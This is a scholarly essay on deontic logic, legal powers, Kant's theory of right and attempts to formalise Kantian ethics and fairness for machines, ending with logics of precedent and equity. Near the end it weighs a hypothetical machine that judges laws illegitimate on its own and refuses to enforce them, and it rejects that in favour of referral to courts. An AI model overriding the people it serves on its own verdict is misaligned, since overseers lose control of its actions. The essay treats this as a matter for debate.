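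Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, collect the papers of DEON 2023, part of a biennial conference series on deontic logic. One of the papers, by Giovanni Sileno, Matteo Pascucci and Réka Markovich, reviews several ways to formalise powers. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot use "counts as" rules, under which an act has a certain legal effect within an institution. In a university department, for instance, a secretary's signature may count as her employer's. Huimin Dong and Olivier Roy use a dynamic logic, in which an act leads from one set of legal relations to another. If [b] means "after Ben accepts" and t means that Ada transfers the land to him, Ben's power is:

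¬O⟨Ada,Ben⟩t ∧ [b]O⟨Ada,Ben⟩t

Ada does not owe him the transfer now, but she will once he accepts. The formula describes this change, and a "counts as" rule specifies which institution recognises it.

A person can have a power without permission to use it, or permission to do something that involves no legal power. Sileno and colleagues point out that, under canon law, a man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but may no longer use them. Ada, likewise, can make a valid sale to Ben even though it wrongs her sister. Someone who smokes where smoking is allowed has a permission but exercises no legal power.

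Much software, including databases such as MySQL, treats giving a user permission to do something as the same as making her able to do it. This works for access to files, but an online market may technically enable a fraudulent scheme that its rules prohibit. A trading program that treated every accepted order as permitted could not recognise the fraud.

### A ruling as the exercise of a power

In the simpler logics, a judge's choice between the two outcomes comes from outside the logic. A logic with powers can represent a judgment, a statute or an executive order, because each is an act that changes people's legal positions.

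Let O now stand for enforceable duties only. On Wright's view, before anyone resolves the case of the minor, the court has neither an enforceable duty to punish her nor one to spare her. Let r be a ruling that exempts her and s a ruling that does not:

¬Op ∧ ¬O¬p ∧ [r]O¬p ∧ [s]Op

A programmer who enters the words of a ruling into the machine on her own initiative does not settle the case, because she lacks the court's power to decide it and so has what is called a disability. A machine can therefore check who made a decision before relying on it. The answer set programs, however, do not distinguish an exception that a court has accepted from one that a programmer has invented.

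Quantifiers can also show how far a ruling reaches. The formula above covers only this girl, whereas a ruling that binds lower courts can change what they must do with every minor who kills:

[r]∀x((k(x) ∧ m(x)) → O¬p(x))

A judge can also have the power to make a ruling she is not permitted to make. If she takes a bribe, she breaches a duty, but her ruling usually binds the parties until a higher court sets it aside. A program that deleted the ruling because the judge acted wrongly would take over the higher court's power.

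On this analysis, part of the justification for a ruling has to come from the rules that give the court its power, but the analysis does not determine which ruling a judge should give.

### When the law is silent

A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition (¬O¬p), whereas a strong permission requires a norm that grants it. Suppose a shop wants to send a delivery robot along a pavement. In one country no law mentions such robots, while in another a national statute allows them on pavements. Today the robot may use the pavement in both countries.

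The difference appears when a city council wants to ban it. Makinson, Alchourrón and Bulygin all saw explicit permission as a way of limiting what lower authorities may prohibit. On that view, the council has the power to ban it in the first country but not in the second. Sileno and colleagues, in the volume by Maranhão and colleagues, add that a strong permission may also give other people a duty not to interfere. If the permitted act is itself a legal act, the person may also acquire a power to have the state recognise it, since the freedom to marry means little if the registrar can refuse to record the marriage.

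Hohfeld would not have read these protections into every permission. He imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling someone that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody if he eats it, and they do not wrong him if they hold on to the dish. Hohfeld criticised an English judge, Lord Lindley, for inferring from a man's liberty to trade as he liked that others had a general duty not to prevent him. Whether there should be such a duty is a question of justice and policy, which logic does not settle. That seems right, so the robot's programmer has to look up whether pedestrians may block its way rather than infer the answer from the word "may".

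If no norm applies, what a machine should do depends partly on whose machine it is. Private people can generally do what the law does not forbid, so a shop's robot can set off. In many legal systems the police need a legal basis for what they do, so a police drone might have to stay on the ground.

Silence also differs from conflict, although a program may fail to prove a prohibition in either case. The driver of the runaway trolley has conflicting duties, and nobody can prove that punishing her would be rightful. Wright argues that this does not make whatever the driver does permitted by default. One could just as well call it wrongful by default, because nobody can prove that leaving the driver unpunished would be rightful either. Wright compares the case to dividing zero by zero, which arithmetic leaves undefined because any number would fit the definition of the result. Before a program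 infers a weak permission, it should therefore check that the prohibition is not missing because of a conflict.

### Kant's permissive law

Kant's theory of property needs more than a weak permission. A woman's innate right of freedom protects an apple in her hand, because anyone who snatches it interferes with her freedom directly, but it does not protect a field that she has fenced and then left. If fencing were merely not forbidden, she could stand in the field, but anyone else could move in when she went home. Kant therefore appeals to a "permissive law" that gives the first occupant a power, in Hohfeld's sense, to put everyone else under a duty to keep off.

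It is an awkward power for Kant to grant, because his argument for public authority denies that anyone can bind others by her own will alone. Brecher, in *Kant on Permissive Law*, compares two established readings and adds a third:

- Reinhard Brandt thinks the law provisionally permits something that is prohibited as such, because legal institutions could not otherwise come into being.
- Joachim Hruschka thinks that taking the land was morally indifferent, neither commanded nor forbidden, and that the law attaches a power to it.
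- Brecher thinks the law is a prohibition with a condition built in. Nobody may bind others unilaterally, except as the first occupant of land before there is a state, in conformity with the idea of a general will and without resisting the founding of a state. An occupant who meets these conditions does nothing wrong, but her title remains provisional until a state exists.

The choice of reading affects what people can complain about later, for example when a landless neighbour seeks redress once there is a state. On Brandt's reading, she can point to an act that was wrong in itself but was legally tolerated for a time. On Brecher's, she has to show that the occupant failed to meet the conditions. On Hruschka's, fencing the land needed no excuse.

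The dispute is partly about what Kant means when he writes that the authorisation would *nicht allemal* concern an indifferent action. Hruschka takes the phrase to mean "not always", which leaves room for permissive laws about some indifferent actions, whereas Brecher takes it to mean "certainly not". The phrase alone is not strong evidence for either reading. But Kant then explains that an indifferent action needs no special law, which favours Brecher. The example of the field also favours Brecher's reading, since putting all other people under a duty is hardly an indifferent act on Kant's principles.

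Brecher's reading also bears on how to write exceptions. In *Towards Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant complains about statutes that prohibit something and then add numbered exceptions, found by "groping among cases that come up". He wants the prohibition to include the condition. Wright's programs gain an exception each time a court accepts one, so they resemble the drafting Kant disliked. An amended homicide statute, (k ∧ ¬m) → Op, is closer to the form he wanted, but he also wanted the condition to follow from a principle.

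### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

The formula O¬h, where h means that a pedestrian gets hurt, does not specify who must do what. John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) uses an operator for "sees to it that", usually shortened to "stit". In one standard version, an agent sees to it that p if p was not already inevitable and her present choice guarantees it, whatever anyone else does.

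With this operator, a duty not to hurt the pedestrian and a duty to protect her become different formulas. For a car c they are:

- O¬(c stit h): the car must not see to it that she gets hurt.
- O(c stit ¬h): the car must see to it that she does not get hurt.

Suppose a van is heading for the pedestrian, and the car, standing at the kerb, could roll forward to shield her. If the car stays put, the van's driver may still brake, so the car sees to neither her injury nor her safety. If the van hits her, the car has breached any legal duty to protect her, but not the duty not to hurt her. A program that stored only O¬h would record the same failure for both vehicles.

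The operator can treat failing to prevent an injury as causing it. Suppose the van's brakes have failed and only the car can save the pedestrian. If the car stays put, it guarantees an injury that it could have prevented, so by the definition it sees to it that she gets hurt. A duty not to hurt her therefore requires the car to rescue her, even where the law imposes no duty to rescue.

The law tells such cases apart by the duties each agent already had. Wright compares the trolley driver with an onlooker on a footbridge, who could stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. The onlooker has no legal duty to save the five people on the track by killing him. The driver already has a legal duty to drive safely, so if she stays on course and the five die, Wright counts this as an action by omission. A machine therefore needs a record of each agent's existing duties as well as a stit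 operator.

### Rights in planning and institutional design

Early formal work on rights, by Kanger and Lars Lindahl, mapped the possible legal relations between two people, but its logic of action was so weak that an agent could derive little from it about what to do. In the volume by Maranhão and colleagues, Dong, Markovich and four co-authors connect rights with planning by adding duties and rights to a logic of beliefs and intentions over time. Their example is a patient with a right to know his hospital test results. His doctor has a duty to inform him, and once she has done so he can choose a treatment. So his right affects which plans he can make, as well as what he can complain about afterwards.

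Sileno and colleagues ask why an institution should create a power. They treat the institution as a single agent whose goals are the duties and permissions it lays down and whose abilities are legal powers. If it has no means of reaching a goal but can create a means, it should do so. They wrote 40 such rules, together with looser variants, as an answer set program and tested it on the freedom to marry. When an authority could give a woman the power to marry but had not done so, the program derived that it should. When she already had the power but someone else could also bring about her marriage, for instance by forcing her, the program derived a prohibition on the other person doing so. It also derived a prohibition on her marrying, because the rules do not distinguish people who may legitimately bring about a marriage from those who may not.

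## Equal freedom and possible consent as formal tests

A legal code can be unjust even if it gives everyone definite rights and duties that never conflict. Suppose a state keeps a register of noble families and enacts three rules. Let n(x) mean that x has a parent on the register, h(x) that x holds high office, and t(x) that x pays a tax to support officeholders.

1. Nobles may hold high office: ∀x(n(x) → Ph(x))
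2. Commoners must not hold high office: ∀x(¬n(x) → O¬h(x))
3. Commoners must pay the tax: ∀x(¬n(x) → Ot(x))

Nobody can be both a noble and a commoner, so the permission in rule 1 and the prohibition in rule 2 never apply to the same person. A commoner can stay out of office and pay the tax, and the law imposes no duties on nobles. People can therefore obey the whole law in every possible situation, which is the strictest kind of consistency.

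Kant gives a law of this type as an example of injustice in his 1793 essay on theory and practice, where he writes that a whole people could not possibly consent to a hereditary privilege of rule. He argues that being born is not something a person does, so it cannot put her at a legal disadvantage, and that everyone must be free to reach any rank that talent, hard work and luck can bring.

Requiring that no rule mention a particular person would not capture this, because the caste law names nobody and the same three conditionals apply to everyone. Banning rules that depend on birth would go too far, because it would also exclude a statute on minors, which depends on date of birth. The two laws have the same logical form but affect people's lives differently, since everyone is a minor for a while but a commoner remains a commoner for life.

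### Which freedoms to limit

The Universal Principle of Right is a test of whether an action can coexist with everyone's freedom. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a difficulty for this idea in a 1973 article on John Rawls, which Wright discusses in her thesis. Equal freedoms have to limit one another, but the idea of equal freedom does not determine which ones should give way. In a debate, for example, rules limit everyone's freedom to speak so that all can be heard. The participants choose those rules because they want a good debate, and would not have arrived at them by trying to give everyone as much freedom as possible.

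Property in land illustrates the problem. One code lets everyone walk across everyone else's fields, while another requires everyone to stay off them: ∀x∀y(x ≠ y → O⟨x,y⟩¬e(x,y)), where e(x,y) means that x enters y's land. Both codes treat all people alike, and people can obey either one without conflict. The first protects freedom of movement, and the second the freedom to use one's land undisturbed. Counting freedoms does not settle the choice, because nobody knows whether a walk across three fields exercises one freedom or three.

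Hart's objection is serious for anyone who hopes to compute a legal code from equal freedom. It is less serious for Kant, who thinks that reason leaves such questions open and that a legislature has to settle them. Scotland and England can have different rules about walkers without either being unjust. But Kant then needs another test to show why the legislature may choose either of these codes but not the caste law.

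### The argument from possible consent

Wright identifies possible consent as this test and formalizes the argument in modal logic in her thesis. In her notation, □ means "it is juridically necessary that", ◇ means "it is juridically possible that", Cx means that x consents to public law, and N stands for a set of conditions.

1. □◇∀xCx: it must be possible for everyone to consent to public law.
2. □(◇∀xCx → N): necessarily, this is possible only if the conditions hold.
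3. Therefore □N: the conditions are juridically necessary.

The argument is valid in any normal modal logic, meaning any that contains axiom K and the rule of necessitation. Let q abbreviate ◇∀xCx. Axiom K gives □(q → N) → (□q → □N). Modus ponens with premise 2 yields □q → □N, and a second application with premise 1 yields □N.

This proof doesn't depend on what q means, so it would work equally well if q meant that everyone owned a bicycle. Wright suggests that Kant's standard draws on possible-worlds semantics, in which something is possible only if it is realised in some accessible world, but the proof doesn't use this feature.

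The argument's conclusions about particular laws therefore come entirely from premise 2. A libertarian could let N mean that nobody pays a tax she has not personally agreed to, and a socialist could let it mean that everyone has enough to live on. Both proofs would be valid, so logic cannot settle their disagreement.

The test also needs a philosophical account of what "possible" means. If ◇ meant psychological possibility, the caste law could pass, because a commoner who believes that God ordained the castes might sincerely consent to them. Wright instead treats consent as a normative power, so the question is whether people have the authority to consent, regardless of what they want. She compares the case to a slavery contract, which could not bind someone who agreed to it because she would be giving up the standing needed to be bound by contracts.

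This argument works well for slavery, but less directly for the caste law. A commoner who cannot become a judge can still make contracts, sue and own a house, so she has not lost the power to consent. To reject the caste law, Kant needs a further premise, that equal civil standing, E, is one of the conditions in N. The argument then gives □E. Since the caste law, L, is incompatible with equal standing, □(L → ¬E), it follows that □¬L. This last step is trivial, but the premise about equal standing needs a defense, which Kant tries to give by arguing that birth is not a deed.

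### Universal laws on a computer

Kant's categorical imperative might provide the missing conditions, and several researchers have tried to compute it. The imperative tests a maxim, the principle on which a person acts, including her purpose. But duties of right concern only outward conduct, so a program that computes the imperative would need some adjustment before a state could use it to test laws.

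The simplest program would check a maxim for contradictions. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) worries that this test might be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. "I will lie to get a loan" contains no contradiction until one adds facts about lending, and the reasoning may then become non-monotonic. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2006) considers three versions of the test, based on consistency alone, non-monotonic common-sense reasoning, and something like belief revision, but does not work out any of them in detail.

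*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) implements Kant's test for maxims in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs. Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. The program classifies a maxim as prohibited if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone adopted the maxim. For example, if everyone short of cash made false promises to repay, lenders would stop lending and the promises would no longer bring in money. This reading of Kant's test, which Singh takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, also covers killing, even though killing would remain physically possible if everyone did it.

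In one of Singh's examples, the program prohibits lies but permits jokes. It assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. A lie would then fail because it has to be believed, but a joke could still work. Singh's version passes all eight of her tests, such as whether obligations ever contradict one another. The underlying logic passes none, and a 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two. These scores are weak evidence of quality, because Singh checked her version against the tests while developing it.

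Singh's program reaches Korsgaard's verdict that lying to the murderer in Kant's dispute with Constant is permissible, but it doesn't reproduce her reasoning. Korsgaard argues that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. Singh includes common-sense assumptions to represent this argument, but according to a comment in the printed proof, the proof doesn't use them.

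Singh's definition of a "well-formed" maxim is also stronger than she seems to intend. She wants to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as eating breakfast when one eats breakfast. But read literally, the printed definition requires C → G to be false in every world, so a well-formed maxim does not achieve its goal in any world. That makes the result about jokes hard to trust, because a goal that is never achieved trivially implies anything, including that somebody believes the falsehood.

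*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) makes the contradiction more explicit. Suppose a job candidate plans to murder her rival to hold the job securely. In a world where everyone with that aim murders rivals, someone will murder her too. She therefore wills both that murder is a way to get a secure job and that it is not. Olson's logic derives this contradiction from two facts supplied by hand: that the plan works only if nobody murders her, and that someone else wants the same job. The logic also prohibits gaining leisure by never helping others, because people need help from others to stay alive and must be alive to will anything.

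Olson uses this last result to derive a duty to help someone. But his definition of obligation replaces the act with its opposite and keeps the purpose, so the duty is to help someone *in order to have leisure*. By the same definition, the prohibition on false promises becomes a duty to refrain, *in order to get travel money*, from making them. Kant certainly did not have these duties in mind. The logic can be used to reject an act done for a given purpose, but not to identify the right purpose for the opposite act.

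### Which description of the act?

All these tests depend on how someone describes the act. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren to get through heavy traffic because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If his plan is to use the siren whenever he really needs to be on time, it fails the test, because if all ambulance drivers did this, the city would crack down and the trick would stop working. If his plan is to use the siren only when he is late for a meeting with his boss in heavy traffic, it passes, because so few ambulance drivers are ever in that situation that the city might never notice.

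Universalising a plan means imagining everyone who fits its description acting on it. A narrower description covers fewer people, and their conduct may be too rare to undermine the practice they exploit. In Singh's extreme case, a man lies for money only "when my name is John Doe".

Hooker and Kim require the most general description that still captures the agent's reasons. They ask whether the driver would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children. If so, the meeting and the boss were not part of his real reason. This is a sensible question to ask a person, but the programmer has to know the answer before the logic can help, and Hooker and Kim leave it to humans to identify these general plans. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring, but the description of the act can still be tailored. He concedes that his logic might permit the murder if someone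 described it as destroying a collection of cells.

Law has one advantage over ethics, which is that statutes describe acts in advance and courts decide whether an act fits the description. But a legislature can tailor descriptions too. In 1910 Oklahoma introduced a literacy test for voters and exempted people who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866 and their descendants. The exemption covered most white citizens and hardly any Black ones, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1915. Because the exemption did not mention race, a program that checked only the wording would have classified it as a general rule about ancestry.

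The caste law passes the universal-law test for a similar reason. The plan "since I have a noble parent, I will hold office and keep commoners out" still works if every noble follows it. It fails the test only if noble birth is not an acceptable reason, which is the point in dispute.

### Other people's plans

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) adds a principle of autonomy, which comes closer to Kant's concern with freedom. It forbids anyone to adopt a plan that she must rationally believe to be incompatible with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. A commoner may plan to become a judge if she is the best-qualified candidate. The nobles' plan to exclude her is incompatible with hers, so the principle can reject the caste law.

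The formal principle has more trouble when a walker plans to cross a field and the farmer plans to keep everyone off it. Interfering with an unethical plan violates nobody's autonomy, so if both plans pass the other tests, each is ethical if the other is not. This has the same structure as the answer set program `p :- not q.` and `q :- not p.`, which has two solutions. Hart's problem therefore arises for the formal principle, and a public authority still has to choose between the plans.

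Kim and colleagues use logical notation but do not define a deductive system or a semantics. Their formulas produce "test propositions", statements that observation must confirm before an act counts as ethical. In the siren example, one would investigate whether drivers would still make way if ambulances used the siren on every trip.

In a harder case, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another vehicle follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the car must brake, because braking might not cause a collision, even if the driver behind is very unlikely to stop in time. Failing to brake, they assume, is bound to interfere with the pedestrian's plans. But the test would require braking even if a bus full of children were almost certain to hit the car. The test depends only on whether two plans can coexist, so it leaves out the size of the risk, which any law of negligence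 has to consider.

The autonomy principle also shows how a program can handle actual consent. In Hooker and Kim's medical example, a machine tells a supervisor when a patient skips his medicine, and the patient then loses certain privileges. If he agreed to this arrangement beforehand, any rational plan he makes to use those privileges already allows for losing them, so the machine doesn't interfere with the plan. His consent is an input to the formula, so the institution's staff have to judge whether he understood the arrangement and had a realistic alternative.

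### Treating people as ends

Another version of the categorical imperative forbids using people merely as means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) expresses it in causal models, which list a person's possible actions, their consequences and whom each consequence helps or harms. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. An action is permissible if, whenever it uses someone as a means, it also treats her as an end.

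The verdict depends on what counts as using someone as a means. On the first reading, an action uses a person if something that affects her helps to achieve the action's goal. On the second, an action uses anyone affected by its direct consequences. If a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, that person's death does not help to save the five. The first reading therefore permits diverting the trolley, and the second forbids it. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice between the readings to the modeller.

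Bentzen and Lindner's principle can be strict. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, he acts wrongly until he makes Alice's happiness one of his goals. But the principle permits Bob to leave Alice to drown, because he does not use her for anything. They therefore add a second principle, under which Bob must choose the permissible act whose goals benefit the most people. They could not represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

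The model also omits possible agreement, which matters more for law and which Kant uses to explain what is wrong with a false promise. Suppose Bob tricks Alice into handing over her savings because he wants to invest them for her, and he succeeds. His goal benefits her, so the model permits the deception. But as Wright's thesis points out, nobody can agree to be deceived, and this holds even if Alice would have handed over the money willingly. The model can permit the caste law for the same reason it permits Bob's deception. If the nobles exclude commoners from office solely to govern well for everyone, the commoners count as ends.

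### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive rights from the nature of action. He argued, roughly, that anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. She needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so she must claim a right to both. Her only ground for the claim is that she acts for purposes, so she must grant the same right to everyone else who does. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. If the argument works, it could support Wright's second premise by showing that certain conditions are essential to any agent, whatever she wants.

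In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller checked Gewirth's argument in Isabelle. They needed a far richer logic than the standard one, with conditional obligations, separate operators for ideal and actual duties, and quantifiers over both individuals and properties. They also needed a notion of validity that depends on the speaker, because Gewirth's agent argues in the first person. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), automated provers helped find and repair some minor problems in the argument.

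A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the formalised premises. Critics of Gewirth mostly attack the step from needing freedom to having a claim on other people. I may need a neighbour's ladder to carry out my plans and still have no right to it. A proof has to include that step, either as a premise or in the definition of a right. The computer can show where the proof introduces it, which is useful to both sides, but a sceptic can still reject it.

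### Fairness as a formula

Fairness might seem easier to formalise than freedom because people can measure it. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (2025), Priya and Rao combine standard deontic logic with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". They apply the resulting logic to COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. They write the desired properties as formulas, and an automated theorem prover checks the systems' data and predictions for counterexamples. Both systems satisfied some properties but failed others concerning fairness and non-discrimination.

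One formal requirement is that a system must not explicitly base decisions on sensitive features such as gender, even if its data include them. This is a narrow idea of fairness. COMPAS does not ask defendants about their race, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true, as a made-up example shows.

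| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Share of reoffenders whom the tool flags | 80% | 80% |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of reoffenders. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that finds any reoffenders can equalise all three measures only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

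Suppose a legislature requires all three kinds of equality. In standard deontic logic this is not a contradiction, because the law could be met in some possible world. By inheritance, it follows that the two groups ought to reoffend at the same rate or that the tool ought never to make a false accusation. This does not help a developer who has to build a tool for the world as it is. Somebody has to decide which measure matters most, just as somebody has to decide between walkers and farmers.

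The temporal operators are useful because they distinguish "It is obligatory that the lender always be fair" from "It is always obligatory that the lender be fair." The first is true if the lender is fair throughout the future of every world that is acceptable today. The second is true if, at each later time, the lender is fair in every world that is acceptable at that time. The two can differ if the standard changes, so a regulator has to decide whether future changes in the law will bind an existing system.

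*Declarative Ethics for AI Systems* (Hooker, 2024) uses modal logic for ethical principles but treats fairness between groups as a problem of maximising social welfare. This allows trade-offs between groups, which a list of strict duties does not. But a caste system might score well on social welfare if the nobles governed efficiently, and Kant would still reject it.

### Laws that bind nobody

Wright distinguishes laws that violate basic rights, which bind nobody, from merely unwise laws, which can still bind. Kant's example of a war tax illustrates a similar distinction. If everyone pays in proportion, citizens may not call the tax unjust because they think the war unnecessary, since the war might be necessary and they could all consent to the tax. But they could not all consent to a tax that the state imposes on some landowners and not on others of the same standing.

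Kant permits less than Wright does in response to an unjust law. He denies that subjects may forcibly resist even an unjust ruler, though he defends their freedom to criticise the government in print. He also requires obedience only in what does not conflict with morality, which allows subjects to refuse a wicked order. A machine that declines to enforce the caste law therefore fits his position better than one that fights the officials who enforce it.

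A machine could check for itself whether each law is legitimate. If it controlled appointments to public office, it could refuse to exclude commoners even if the nobles controlled every court. But its verdict would depend on contestable premises and descriptions. It might accept a caste law worded like Oklahoma's exemption, or reject a valid tax because its programmers had included a libertarian condition. If thousands of offices used the same software, they would all make the same mistake. The machine would also be deciding what everyone's rights are, which on Kant's account no private person may do.

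If the designers check the laws instead, people at least make the judgment, but the decision is still private, and the manufacturer may have a commercial interest in the answer. Even a conscientious expert can't be relied on to judge correctly. Kant himself denied the vote to women and to men who worked as servants, and thought this compatible with everyone's equality as subjects.

Courts have the best claim to decide, because a constitution can empower them to do so in public and subject to appeal. But an unjust state may have unjust courts. Human officials sometimes delay or quietly refuse to carry out a cruel law, but a machine that defers completely to the courts would apply the caste law to every commoner until a judge stopped it.

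German constitutional law offers a compromise. An ordinary judge who believes that a statute she must apply is unconstitutional may not ignore it, but must suspend the case and refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. A machine could do the same when a law appears to violate one of a short list of published constitutional conditions. The machine would not declare the law void, but would not enforce it while the question was pending.

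Suspension can also do harm. If the machine suspends a tax, hospitals may go unpaid. If it suspends an appointment, the office may stay empty or the noble who now holds it may remain. The legislature or the constitutional court would therefore need to decide in advance what happens during a suspension and how quickly someone must issue a ruling.

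## Cases the written law does not settle

A legitimate law can still leave a machine without an answer. A word in a statute may not clearly fit the facts, a clear rule may give an unfair result, or two duties may conflict before any authority has ruled on them. A logic that detects conflicts between rules will identify the conflicting duties but miss the unclear word and the unfair result.

### Rules for applying rules

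Suppose a city bans vehicles from its park, and a child arrives on a pedal tractor with a small trailer. The city could add a rule that a vehicle is anything built to transport people or goods. Someone would then have to judge whether the trailer is built to transport goods or is only a toy, and would also have to judge how to apply any further rule about toys.

Kant argues in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A132–134) that any rule for applying rules is itself a rule, so it also calls for judgment. He concludes that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. A judge may know the whole legal code and still misapply it, either because she lacks this talent or because she has had too little practice with real cases.

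H. L. A. Hart used his example of a ban on vehicles in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to explain what he called the open texture of legal language. The word "vehicle" clearly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Maxims of interpretation reduce such doubts but do not remove them, because the maxims also contain general words. Hart added a reason that is missing from Kant's argument. The people who enacted the ban never imagined the toy car, so they never decided whether children's enjoyment should give way to peace and quiet in the park.

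If applying a rule takes only a trained talent, a machine might acquire it. An image classifier learns from thousands of labelled photographs and then sorts new ones without consulting a definition, much as Kant thought examples sharpen judgment. But the toy car case requires a choice between two aims. On Wright's account, whoever makes that choice for other people needs public authority, and a good record on past examples does not confer it.

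Wright's answer set programs begin after somebody has made these judgments. In the shooting case from Wright's thesis, the definition of murder and the facts that satisfy it look like this:

```
murder(A) :- malice(I), kill(A), person(P).
malice(intent).  kill(shooting).  person(chilly).
```

The programmer enters malice as a fact, and the solver only applies the rule. In a real trial, a jury might spend days deciding whether the defendant acted with malice. The rule also does not connect the malice with the killing, because I, A and P are separate variables. If a case involved one deliberate shooting and one accidental one, the program would classify both as murder.

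### Reasoning from earlier decisions

Courts narrow open terms by deciding cases. Logics of precedent, which describe how one decision limits the next, offer the best answer so far to the problem of open texture. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out two such logics, both due to John Horty. In his reason model, a past case consists of an outcome, factors that each favour one side, and a reason. The reason consists of the factors favouring the winner that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh all those favouring the loser.

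Suppose a court has held that an electric scooter is a vehicle because it has a motor. Two delivery robots are now about to enter the park.

| | Factors for "vehicle" | Factors against | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter | motor, heavy | slow, quiet | Vehicle, because it has a motor |
| Robot A | motor | slow | Must be "vehicle" |
| Robot B | motor | slow, no rider | Open |

The scooter decision ranks {motor} above {slow, quiet}, and therefore also above {slow} alone. To exempt robot A, a court would have to rank {slow} above {motor}, which contradicts the precedent. To exempt robot B, the court can also cite the absence of a rider. Ranking {slow, no rider} above {motor} does not contradict the precedent, because the scooter had a rider and the earlier court never weighed that factor. The court could also decide that robot B is a vehicle. Either ruling adds a ranking that later courts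 have to respect.

Horty's result model is less demanding. It treats all the winning side's factors as the reason, so the scooter decision only ranks {motor, heavy} above {slow, quiet}. A precedent in this model applies only to cases at least as strong for the same side. Robot A is not heavy, so the court is free to exempt it. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* gives simple tests for whether a precedent forces a decision. The tests are based on the relevant differences between the two cases, and a program can run them quickly.

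These logics have an advantage over a programmer's own ranking because their rankings come from courts, but courts can contradict one another. In a trade-secrets example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), one plaintiff won, and a later plaintiff with a stronger claim lost. A third case then has to go to the plaintiff under the first precedent and to the defendant under the second. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) records the court and time of each decision, so it can express rules such as preferring a higher court, but someone still has to choose when the two decisions have equal authority.

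The factors also come from outside the logic. CATO, an older system whose representation of cases inspired several of these models, has 13 factors for each side of a trade-secrets dispute. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), people assign them to a case by recognising typical patterns of facts. Somebody likewise has to judge whether robot A counts as slow.

Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a version with several layers between basic factors and the final issue. Earlier decisions could then help establish that a robot is slow, given its top speed and the crowds in the park. Unaided judgment is then applied to simpler questions, but the lowest layer still depends on it, as Kant's argument implies. A fixed list of factors also excludes considerations that nobody has thought of yet, such as whether a robot films the children it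 passes.

Why a past decision should count at all is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus on the rational basis of arguments from past decisions, or even on whether they have one. Wright's view suggests that the decisions of courts with the power to bind later ones count because those courts have settled a dispute on everyone's behalf. This reason doesn't apply to courts without that power, whose decisions can at most persuade.

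### A right that no court can enforce

Kant discusses unfair results under the heading of equity in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:234–235). In his example, a servant agrees to work for a year for a fixed wage, but by the end of the year the currency has lost much of its value. The contract is clear and says nothing about inflation. The servant has a claim in equity to more money, but a judge cannot award it because the contract gives her no basis for determining how much.

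Kant insists that the servant is appealing to a right, not asking for kindness, but the right lacks the conditions a judge needs to enforce it. Kant therefore thinks a court of equity is a contradiction in terms. He accepts the old saying that the strictest right is the greatest wrong, but holds that the law cannot cure this evil and that such claims belong to the court of conscience. His one exception is that a judge may and should listen to equity when her own rights are at stake. For instance, the crown should compensate people for losses suffered in its service, even if it could strictly refuse because they had served at their own risk.

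German courts faced the servant's problem on a huge scale during the hyperinflation of 1923, when debtors could repay mortgages with nearly worthless banknotes. That November, the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, held that good faith could require debtors to pay more than the nominal sum. A statute of 1925 then revalued mortgages at a general rate of 25% of their original gold value. The ruling counts against Kant's claim that courts cannot help, but the statute supports his diagnosis, because the creditors' claims became easy to enforce once the legislature had supplied a figure.

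Equity is a problem for anyone who wants to encode justice because it doesn't fit the definition of a duty of right as one that others may rightfully enforce. If a programmer stores only enforceable duties, she leaves out the servant's claim. If she classes the claim as a matter of ethics, she treats a right as a request for generosity. She could add a separate class of claims that nobody may enforce, but she would then have to specify what the machine should do with them.

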